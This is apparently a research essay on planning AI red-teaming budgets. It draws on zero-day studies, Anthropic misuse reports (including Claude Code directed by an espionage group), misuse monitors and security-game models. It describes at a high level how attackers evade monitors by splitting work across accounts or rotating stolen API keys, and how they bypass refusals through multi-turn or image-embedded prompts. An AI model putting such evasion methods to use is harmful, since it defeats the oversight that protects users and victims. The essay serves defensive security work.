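These attacks went unnoticed partly because they were rare. Fifteen of the 18 flaws turned up on no more than 102 of the 11 million computers, and four on just one. But they were also concealed. Symantec had the evidence all along, and collecting more of the same records would not have exposed the attacks. To find them, the researchers had to learn which files were malicious and then look for those files in old records. Even then, they missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported for those years.

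Each time an AI developer learns of a new jailbreak, it could search its stored conversations for earlier uses. This would give a rough idea of how long attackers had been using such methods unnoticed, but it would miss any uses in conversations the developer had not kept.

After a flaw became public, attacks on it rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and virus detections afterward. Still, a defender who ranked the flaws by early attacks would have put some of the most important ones near the bottom. The researchers did not examine motives, so the early counts may have been low because attackers were using the flaws sparingly, or simply because few people knew about them.

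*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examines more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a group that develops them. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from the time the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a predictor.

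In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile, which Axelrod and Iliev would call a persistence of about 94%. Persistence that high makes waiting attractive when the stakes vary a lot. Exploits that the group bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people already knew about them.

These figures can't be applied directly to AI safeguards. A software company has to get its customers to install a patch, and attackers can go on exploiting those who don't. An AI developer can update a classifier on its own servers for everyone at once, so an exposed jailbreak may lose its value faster, which gives attackers more reason to hide it. But a patch usually removes one specific error, while a fix for one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, and an attacker who has plenty of substitutes has less reason to hide any one of them.

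Jailbreaks also probably don't stay usable for as long as software flaws, because developers replace their models every few months and many people are looking for jailbreaks using the same public techniques. An attacker who saves a jailbreak for later therefore runs a greater risk of losing it. Attacks on a hosted AI model also have to pass through the developer's servers, whereas a software company often can't see an attack on a customer's computer.

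Even for software, the old figures may no longer hold. Schneier (2026) notes that Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 570 flaws in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that when defenders find flaws faster, attackers should wait less before using the ones they have. Large automated searches for jailbreaks could have the same effect on AI misuse. If so, adversarial testing would make hoarding jailbreaks less worthwhile, as well as finding weaknesses to fix.

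### Attackers who don't hide

The concealment argument may overstate how strategic most attackers are. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) starts from the fact that new exploits are expensive to develop. An attacker whose current exploit still makes money has no reason to pay for another until enough targets have installed the patch. The model predicts that attackers who target many computers will mostly choose easy flaws, use only one for each version of a program and be slow to adopt new ones.

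Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. Earlier research had also found that attacks concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. If people who misuse AI behave similarly, last month's attacks are a good guide to next month's, and developers have good reason to consider them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which makes a technique hard to keep secret. They also say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

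However, the software data came from attacks that Symantec had recognized, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Allodi and colleagues also distinguish mass attackers from specialized groups that choose a few valuable targets and tailor an attack to each. They describe these groups as a small fraction of the total, but such groups can still do most of the harm. If one attack in 100 comes from such a group and does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary attack, it accounts for about 91% of the harm.

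### Attempts that leave traces

Even a careful attacker usually has to practice on the real product, because a downloadable model doesn't come with the developer's classifiers or account monitoring, and the attacks in the Center for AI Safety's example still failed on nearly half of the harmful goals. Attackers also succeed more often when they persist, but longer conversations give the developer more to notice. In Cisco tests that Tabuchi reports, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted about 98% of single-message attacks but only 88.8% of those that continued over several messages.

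Given this reply, attacks that need a lot of trial and error are unlikely to stay completely secret, but the developer may still not recognize the practice as preparation for an attack. A quarter of the regular users in the UK survey had tried to get past a refusal, and a serious attacker's first attempts may look much like theirs.

Long agent tasks should be harder to hide because the agent must run many steps on the developer's model. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that groups related activity from many accounts as it happens. When a group reaches a set threshold, a language model reviews its conversations together to judge whether they are part of a misuse campaign. Anthropic has exposed at least one real campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

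*Magnet* (2026) deals with cases in which no single conversation looks harmful. A monitor that summarizes everything can lose a few suspicious items among many innocent ones. Magnet instead keeps a record of components that could add up to a harmful capability. Each new component stays in the record permanently, while harmless or repeated sessions add nothing, so large amounts of ordinary activity don't dilute the evidence. The method assumes that sessions are independent, and it was not tested on agents that remember earlier work.

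Monitors like these raise the chance of detection in the formula, which makes telemetry a better basis for choosing tests. But they have no data on an attacker until that attacker starts using the product. If someone has saved an attack for later, its first traces may appear when the harmful task is already under way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that for many kinds of misuse, detection after the fact may come too late.

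## What attackers who were caught reveal

A developer can also base its test plan on records of attackers it has already caught. These records are more relevant to misuse than general traffic because they describe people who were trying to do harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds such people through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. But the methods that appear most often in these records are not the most dangerous, and the records leave out attackers who were never detected.

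### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. Anthropic banned others during the year, but the team chose these because it knew enough about the users' activity to classify their methods. Someone banned after two or three requests is therefore less likely to be in the sample.

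The team summarized each account's activity and matched the attack methods in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what cyberattackers do. The catalogue lists techniques, such as sending phishing emails, under 14 broader tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The team recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

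Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted to cause, and the actual or potential impact.

### Why the score adds its components

Classic formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues added the components instead, because they wanted to know which accounts deserved attention even when one component was missing or unknown.

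They give two examples. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that spreads by itself. The user meant no harm, so a multiplied score would be zero, although the model has just made a dangerous tool. Someone else might openly set out to write malware and succeed, but investigators find no victim. The multiplied score would again be zero, just when the developer would most like to catch the attacker.

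The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. If each component ran from 0 to 10, the malware writer with no known victim might get 10, 10 and 0, and a middling attacker who has done some damage might get 6, 6 and 6. Adding the components puts the malware writer slightly ahead, by 20 to 18, while multiplying them puts the other attacker ahead, by 216 to 0.

Adding the component scores is probably better for investigators, since a zero for impact often means only that nobody has found the victim yet. It is less suitable for dividing a testing budget, because the formula for ordinary harm multiplies frequency by loss and so needs a scale where twice the number means twice the harm. A risk score of 80 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 40, and a scale that stops at 100 can't show that one attack did 1,000 times as much damage as another.

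### Common methods and dangerous attackers

Most of the banned users wanted help preparing attacks. The most common request, from 69% of accounts, was for malware and other tools, and 65% disguised files or code to make them harder to detect. Far fewer used Claude once they were inside a victim's network. Lateral movement, or moving from one computer to another within the network, made up 0.7% of the recorded actions and involved 54 accounts.

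Those 54 accounts had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement indicated high risk far more strongly than any other technique. Several other methods used inside networks, such as stealing stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. Common methods such as targeted phishing hardly distinguished the most dangerous accounts from the least dangerous.

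If a team divided 1,000 hours of testing in proportion to the recorded actions, lateral movement would get seven hours. Multiplying each tactic's frequency by the mean score of the accounts that used it would raise lateral movement's share by only about a fifth, to roughly eight hours, because the scores are so close together. A team can use the scores to decide which methods to look at first, but it still needs a separate estimate of the damage each method could do.

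Lateral movement may be linked to high scores partly because the score includes impact, and someone moving through a network usually has a real victim. The team did rule out a similar problem with technical skill. Removing skill from the score left the ranking of the 832 accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

The low count for lateral movement is also hard to interpret. Perhaps few attackers got that far, or those who did had other tools, or Claude refused to help. A red team would respond differently in each case, so it needs to know how many people were refused such help as well as how many received it.

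Counting techniques also fails to single out the most dangerous attacker in the study, GTG-1002. This is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company exposed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more techniques.

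GTG-1002 differed from the other attackers in how it combined the techniques. The group connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools and had Claude run the operation, from scouting targets to taking data. Claude carried out commands and decided what to do next, whereas most of the other attackers used it mainly to write code. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI that runs an attack on its own, so this behavior was missing from the 13,873 recorded actions, and a testing plan based on those counts would include no tests for it.

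A red team that tested each of the 30 techniques separately could miss the danger, so testers have to run the whole sequence against one victim.

### What the choice of interface predicts

About 80% of the banned users had misused Claude Code. But Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk scores between those who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools. The interface on which Anthropic caught these attackers therefore doesn't help identify the most dangerous ones.

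For a plan that sets weights by configuration, the study doesn't support giving coding agents extra weight for severity on the assumption that attackers who use them are more dangerous than those who use a chat window. The 80% figure may also be inflated, so a team that followed it could do too much of its testing in Claude Code. The researchers selected accounts for which they had detailed records of what someone did, and coding sessions tend to leave such records.

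Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that Claude Code attracts attackers more than other interfaces do. If 80% of all hacking-related requests came through Claude Code, attackers would be using it at the same rate as everyone else. The developer would need to compare the share of attackers who use Claude Code with the share among legitimate users doing similar work.

The interface is also only one part of a configuration. GTG-1002 was dangerous largely because of the tools it attached to Claude Code, which thousands of harmless customers use without those tools. Weights based on a session's tools and permissions would probably be more informative than weights based on its interface, although the study did not test this.

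### Who gets caught

Detection bias is the distortion in a record of attacks that contains only those the defender noticed. For an account to enter the study's sample, Anthropic had to at least notice it, decide to ban it, and learn enough about the attacker's methods to classify them. Attackers who hide well are less likely to be noticed, and so less likely to appear in the sample.

The same bias makes trends harder to interpret. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they point to more requests for work inside networks. For example, techniques for finding user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, while the development of tools such as malware fell by 12%.

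In the first half there was about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones, and in the second there were about 1.3 for every one. If better detection alone explains this rise, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk attacker, relative to a low-risk one, must have grown about 2.5 times in six months. That is a large improvement, so some of the change is probably real. The shift toward work inside networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the same accounts and better detection of dangerous attackers would produce it too.

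Anthropic has since expanded its detection of the techniques associated with high scores. This should stop more attacks, but it will also make those techniques more common in future records, even if attackers' behavior stays the same. A team that weighted its tests by each year's bans could therefore test mostly for techniques its detectors already find.

### Almost no misuse of the strongest models

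Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. Nearly all involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more capable Fable and Mythos models was illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's outputs to train another.

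Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how misuse is spread across its models. Anthropic found little misuse of Fable and Mythos, but whether testers should give those models less attention depends on why.

One explanation for the lack of harmful cyber activity, and the one Anthropic gives, is that safeguards greatly reduce what these models will do for an attacker. The bug bounty for Fable 5 supports this, since it turned up no universal jailbreak. An attacker whom Fable refuses can go back to an older model, and the September report gives many examples of attackers who did serious damage with those.

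A model with weak safeguards may also have a clean record because attackers had little access to it. Guru and colleagues report that in June 2026, Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public. A Russian-speaking criminal known as GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including breaking into companies that work with AI developers, and every attempt failed.

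Anthropic may have missed some cases. Several attackers in the report used API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model, stolen from Anthropic's customers. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. Anthropic eventually found both, but anyone skilled enough to get past the safeguards on Fable or Mythos may well be better at hiding too.

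A clean record is more reassuring when the chance of detection is high. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of noticing each case of serious misuse, the chance of missing five out of five would be only about 3%. If it had a 1% chance of noticing each case, the chance of missing 300 out of 300 would be about 5%.

Records of failed attempts would help distinguish between the explanations. Many refused attacks on Fable would suggest that the safeguards are holding, while very few would suggest that attackers lack access or interest. Neither result would rule out missed cases, so the developer would still need to test its monitors with attacks by its own staff.

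None of the three explanations is a reason to test the strongest models less. Safeguards that work today need further testing as attackers improve, and access limits loosen when a model goes on general release. If Anthropic has missed cases, these models need more testing than their record suggests.

### The case for realistic attackers

Testers can learn from known attackers without dividing their testing budget in proportion to how often each kind of attacker was caught. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Scale AI, argues that much academic research on red teaming addresses the wrong problems. It recommends starting with a realistic threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want, what resources they have and how often they can try.

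An attack that needs unlimited attempts and doesn't hide its purpose is unrealistic on a commercial product, because the developer could ban the user or fix the weakness. Wang and colleagues would prioritize testing attacks that develop over a conversation, since models trained to resist single messages often remain vulnerable to them. They would also test the whole system, including the monitors meant to catch the attacker.

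Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, reached similar conclusions from work at Microsoft. They advise testers to start with the harm a product could do and work backwards to how someone might cause it. They also recommend prioritizing simple techniques, because real attackers are more likely to use them. In one test, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the team put the same kind of instructions on a picture.

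Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool an AI phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo, rather than the mathematical methods that dominate academic research. A team that spent its budget on those methods would have learned little about the attacks that were getting through.

Making tests realistic can also save effort. If a small model can't read text in an unusual encoding, there is no need to test it with requests hidden that way. Similarly, an agent developer could skip attacks that depend on a tool the agent doesn't have.

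The main weakness of this advice is that attackers' habits depend on the defenses they face. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that attackers rarely use resource-intensive methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. Once a developer has blocked the easy methods, the remaining attackers are those willing to use more resources, and earlier records provide little information about them. The advice therefore fits lightly protected products best and is less useful for safeguards against biological weapons, on which some companies have already spent heavily.

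Assumptions about what is realistic can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues assume that bans limit how often an attacker can try, but someone with a supply of stolen API keys loses only one key with each ban. Wang and colleagues also warn that testers and real attackers differ in skill, resources and motivation, and that success rates can mislead. A team that tries one jailbreak and succeeds reports a 100% success rate. If it had also tried 99 that didn't work, it would report 1%, although the model would be just as vulnerable.

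Wang and colleagues want testers to anticipate future threats as well, so a realistic attacker can be one nobody has caught yet. Known cases still supply methods to imitate. In the September report, a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had one agent divide the work among many others and saved its targets and stolen passwords between sessions. A red team could test whether a developer's monitors detect work divided in this way, even if this is rare.

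Waiting for such methods to become common before testing against them would be risky. When Anthropic exposed GTG-1002 in November 2025, it was a single group working in an unusual way. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone, partly because anyone could download software that does much of the same work. In November 2025, a plan weighted by the frequency of past attacks would have given this method very little testing.

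### How software security ranks flaws

Software companies and their customers have long had a similar problem, and they have far more data about it. They know of many more flaws than they can fix, so they often start with those that attackers have used or seem likely to use.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known record of past attacks, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions from January 1 to November 27, 2026, up 45% from 224 in the same period of 2025. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* puts the list's total at 1,805.

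The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, using evidence such as whether attack code is public. Version 5 came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 published flaws. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, a company that helps build the system, reports that version 5 scores 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

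*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared several rules for choosing which flaws to fix, using an earlier version of EPSS and attacks that sensors detected in December 2022. A rule's efficiency is the share of the flaws it chose that attackers exploited, and its coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it chose. CVSS, the standard severity score, rates flaws from 0 to 10.

| Flaws to fix | Share of all published flaws | Efficiency | Coverage |
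|---|---|---|---|
| Those on the CISA list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Same number of flaws, chosen by EPSS | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |

These results are the best argument for weighting by known attackers. For the same amount of work, prioritizing by EPSS covered almost three times as many exploited flaws as prioritizing by severity. A team that considers only how bad an attack could be may spend most of its time on attacks that nobody attempts. The CISA list was fairly efficient but missed about 94% of the flaws under attack, so a list of confirmed cases can be a good starting point but inadequate on its own.

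However, EPSS is trained on the same kind of sensor data that researchers use to evaluate it. The sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature, and they mostly cover attacks over a network. The comparison therefore shows that EPSS predicts widespread attacks that sensors can detect. It is much weaker evidence about rare, targeted attacks, which are the closest equivalent to the misuse that worries AI developers most.

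EPSS looks much weaker in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), which examined 1,226 flaws on the CISA list. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% had ever had an EPSS score of at least 0.5, and 22.4% had no score. The 0.5 threshold is a harsh test, because a flaw can be a high priority with a much lower score. In the 2023 comparison, fixing everything that scored at least 0.088 covered 82% of exploited flaws. The 2025 study also predates EPSS version 5. But no threshold would have flagged the flaws that had no score, and attackers had already used those flaws before EPSS could have given any warning.

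Under a June 2026 directive (CISA, 2026), US federal agencies now decide how quickly to fix a flaw by considering whether it is on the list of flaws attackers are known to have exploited, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and can sometimes leave the least dangerous until a system's next major upgrade.

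CISA lists software flaws without waiting for widespread damage. On October 26, 2026, it added two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, the security firm CrowdStrike had said three days earlier that it had seen only probing and failed attempts. An AI developer could likewise test its safeguards against a new misuse method as soon as someone tries it, without waiting for an attempt to succeed.

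An AI developer could copy the combination of factors more easily than the predictions. Researchers have already found and catalogued the software flaws that EPSS scores, so it can score flaws that nobody has attacked yet. There is no comparable catalogue of jailbreaks, so a red team has to discover a jailbreak before anybody can estimate how likely attackers are to use it.

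## What happens when attackers respond to the testing plan

Planning around a forecast of how likely an attack is, such as EPSS, works as long as attackers don't change their choices in response to the plan. If a developer tests three configurations heavily and a fourth lightly, attackers have a reason to prefer the fourth, so relying on the forecast can make it wrong. Researchers who study terrorism and airport security usually deal with this by planning against the attacker's best response to the plan. In the example with four configurations, this approach cuts the worst harm from one attack by 98% compared with risk weighting, but makes ordinary harm about four times as large.

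### Chance and strategy

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, distinguish uncertainty due to chance, as with an earthquake, from uncertainty due to an opponent who wants the defender to lose. They calculated how to divide a limited budget among several sites in each case, assuming that every dollar spent on a site reduces the damage there by the same amount. They found that a defender facing chance should concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, while one facing an opponent should spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both approaches differ from the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

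The four-configuration example shows how a forecast can fail. In this hypothetical case, the failure formula and losses are the same as before (1 in A, 20 in B, 10 in C and 200 in D), and the developer's records show that 60% of past attackers used B, 39% used C and 1% used D. The plan that minimizes the expected loss from such attackers allocates about 431 hours to B, 318 to C and 251 to D. If future attackers follow the same pattern, the expected loss is about 0.24 per attack.

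After that testing, however, the expected damage from an attack would be 8.1 for D, compared with 0.5 for A, 0.21 for C and 0.14 for B. An attacker who notices this will choose D every time, and the loss will be about 33 times the prediction, even if the 1% figure accurately described past attackers.

The formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence has the same weakness, because "threat" is the probability of an attack. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that directly estimating what an intelligent opponent will do can produce ambiguous or mistaken results. Cox also criticizes the formula for ignoring correlations among its parts. For instance, a safeguard might fail 20% of the time after half of its updates and never after the others. If an attacker checks each update and attacks only after the weak ones, the average threat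 is 0.5 and the average vulnerability is 0.1. Multiplying these averages predicts a successful attack after 5% of updates, but the true figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

Records of past attacks can even point the wrong way. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, invented a history in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did. A defender would naturally strengthen the defenses against type A. But elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary ones most of the type B attacks:

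| Attackers | Success with type A | Success with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All | 46% | 11% |

Type B attacks are nearly twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks for both groups. If better defenses against type A push attackers toward type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. An AI developer could make the same mistake if skilled attackers have so far preferred one interface, perhaps only because they already knew it.

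Some would keep the formula. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts. The two views are compatible if the defender treats threat as dependent on the defenses, as Cox recommends. In a two-level model, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible plan, then chooses the plan under which that response does the least damage.

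### A game in which the defender moves first

The best-known model of this kind is the Stackelberg security game. A defender with limited resources commits to a plan for protecting a set of targets, and an attacker observes the plan and picks the best target. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with four targets and two guards:

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Best chance of a guard |
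|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | 67% |

With these chances, the attacker's expected payoff is zero at every target. At target 4, for example, it is 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 5 = 0. If the defender moved ten percentage points of coverage from target 4 to target 2, the payoff at target 4 would rise to 1.5 and the attacker would choose that target. Target 4 is worth ten times as much to the attacker as target 1, but it needs only a third more protection because the penalty for being caught there is also larger.

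The guards have to move at random, because an attacker who knew that target 1 was unguarded on Tuesdays would attack then. Los Angeles International Airport began using this method in 2007 to place checkpoints on its access roads, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used it since 2009 to assign marshals to flights.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to decide how many reviewers should red team a model in each field, such as coding, medicine or law. The paper has no experiments, and Kim and colleagues list several unsolved problems. One is that many AI tasks combine several steps and tools, so it isn't clear what should count as a separate target.

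Safeguard testing also differs from guarding an airport because a repair stays in place after the testers leave. Testers can therefore divide their hours without randomizing who is protected on a given day. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) uses a model that is a closer match. In it, money spent on a target steadily lowers the chance that an attack on it will succeed, and the attacker chooses the target for which the chance of success multiplied by the target's value is highest.

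### The worst-case plan for four configurations

In the agent example, a configuration's value to the attacker is its failure chance times the loss. Traffic shares don't matter, because the attacker needs only one way in. If testing time follows traffic, configuration D gets one hour and its value is about 99. Risk weighting gives D 112 hours, which lowers its value to about 33, still far above the 0.55 of the next best option, C.

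To minimize the attacker's best option, the developer keeps moving hours to whichever configuration is currently worth the most. This stops helping when every tested configuration is worth the same amount, *V*:

0.5 × *Lᵢ* × exp(−*hᵢ*/100) = *V*

Solving for the hours gives:

*hᵢ* = 100 × ln(0.5 × *Lᵢ*/*V*)

Before any testing, the four configurations are worth 0.5, 10, 5 and 100. If B, C and D share the 1,000 hours, then:

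ln *V* = (ln 10 + ln 5 + ln 100 − 10)/3 ≈ −0.494

This makes *V* about 0.61. A is worth only 0.5 without any testing, so it gets no hours. B gets about 280, C 210 and D 510. The price is more ordinary harm:

| Plan | Hours for A, B, C, D | Attacker's best option | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By traffic | 700, 240, 59, 1 | 99 | 0.48 |
| By risk | 238, 430, 220, 112 | 33 | 0.13 |
| Equal hours | 250 each | 8.2 | 0.26 |
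| Worst case | 0, 280, 210, 510 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The worst-case plan allows slightly more ordinary harm than the traffic plan. About two thirds of the ordinary harm under the worst-case plan comes from A, which has 70% of the traffic and gets no testing. Dividing the hours equally requires no information about traffic, losses or attackers, yet an attacker can do only a quarter as much harm as under risk weighting.

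Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found in *Choosing What to Protect* that a defender sometimes does best to leave a location unprotected, and may even prefer it to stay vulnerable when better protection would cost nothing. This is because a target whose loss would do little harm can draw an attacker away from one whose loss would do more. With 60 more hours, though, the worst-case plan in the example would also include testing for A.

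Testers also have a long-run reason to give every configuration some hours. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing will eventually close every hole in a finite system if each remaining attack always has at least some minimum chance of being found, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 10,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,220 rounds give 95% confidence that none remain. If testers never test configuration A, the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that work only on A.

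Whether it is worth planning for attackers who adapt depends on how many do. Shan and Zhuang modeled an attacker who is strategic with some probability and otherwise chooses targets with fixed probabilities. Using data on 47 US urban areas, they found that plans based on game theory were generally better even when the attacker was considerably more likely to be non-strategic than strategic.

For the agent product, if most harmful requests follow the traffic but a small share come from attackers who pick their best option, the worst-case plan beats risk weighting once that share passes about 1.2%, or one request in 80. The threshold is so low because a single attack on D does so much damage under risk weighting.

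### What attackers know and can do

The worst-case plan assumes an attacker who knows where testing was thin, can reach every configuration, and picks the most damaging one. Few real attackers fit this description. Kim and colleagues call the assumption conservative because attackers often learn only part of a plan, and a defense that works against a well-informed attacker should also work against others.

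In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues examined the case where the attacker can't see the plan. They proved that in many security games the defender can still safely use the same plan, because it remains a best response. The result requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, and it often fails when an attacker can strike several targets at once.

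That exception matters for AI products because one person can open sessions in many configurations. In the four-configuration example, the worst-case plan also minimizes the total damage from attacking all four, so the exception doesn't change which plan is best. With other relationships between testing and failure, the two plans could differ.

An attacker may be able to find a weak safeguard without seeing the testing plan, by trying a few requests in each configuration. Brown and Cox show how research by attackers can upset a defender's calculations even when the plan is secret. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can save 900,000 of those lives by defending heavily against one attack, or 800,000 by defending partly against both.

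B looks like the obvious choice for an attacker, which suggests defending only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker will then try A. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defense saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Which plan is better can depend more on what attackers can access than on what they know. If D is open only to vetted customers and no attacker can get in, an attacker's best remaining option is worth about 0.55 under risk weighting and 0.61 under the worst-case plan, so risk weighting is better against attackers as well as in ordinary use. A developer should be very sure of its access controls before relying on this, given how many of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen API keys.

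Attackers' skill and resources also matter, since an amateur with a weekend and a state agency with two years may have different best options in the same product. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and available time, and stating these assumptions before an evaluation begins. When setting a testing budget, the developer could calculate the best option for each type of attacker separately.

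Many attackers also stick with what they know, as Allodi and colleagues found with software exploits. To allow for this, some security games described by Sinha and colleagues have the attacker choose at random but favor attractive, poorly defended targets. Such imperfect choices don't help the developer much in the agent example, because under risk weighting, an attacker who picked configurations at random in proportion to their value would still choose D about 98% of the time. Past records are, however, a reasonable guide to attackers who ignore the values and repeat old methods.

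Some attackers may give up altogether. Majumdar and Chavan model a race in which the attacker chooses how hard to search for a weakness after seeing how quickly the defender finds weaknesses and how quickly it repairs the ones attackers exploit. The attacker's chance of winning is:

1 − √(*m* × *μ*/*θ*)

*m* is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, and *μ* is the repair rate after a successful attack. The threshold *θ* rises with the value of an attack and falls with the cost of searching. If *m* × *μ* is a quarter of *θ*, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling the product reduces the chance of success to about 29%, and once the product reaches *θ*, the attacker stops trying.

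Deterring every attack can cost more than the attacks it prevents, in which case the defender's best choice is to accept some risk. In the model, as a weak defender gets better at finding holes, the attacker at first searches harder, and this effort peaks when the attacker's chance of success has fallen to 50%. A rise in attempted attacks in the traffic could therefore mean that testing is working. Majumdar and Chavan tested the model only in simulations, so nobody yet knows whether people who misuse AI behave this way.

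### When the worst case is a guess

The worst-case plan doesn't use traffic shares, so it depends heavily on the loss estimates. Underestimating D's loss does more harm than overestimating it. If a failure in D would really cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, the plan above leaves an attacker with an option worth 6.1, compared with 1.3 under a plan based on the correct figure. If the true loss is only 20, the two values are 0.61 and 0.33.

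Assuming the worst whenever there is doubt can waste testing hours on dangers that don't exist. Someone on the team might suggest a fifth attack route, E, with a loss of 10,000, though nobody has shown that it is possible. If the developer includes E in the worst-case calculation on the same terms as the others, E takes about 671 of the 1,000 hours, leaving 280 for D, 49 for B, and none for C. If E turns out to be impossible, the attacker's best real option is worth 6.1, ten times what it would have been if the developer had ignored the suggestion.

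Worst-case planning doesn't discount E for being implausible, so the developer has to decide which attacks are credible before doing the calculation. This is a milder form of the kind of probability judgment that Cox criticizes. The developer has to judge whether an attack could work for anyone, which a red team can investigate directly and which is much easier to find out than how often attackers will choose it.

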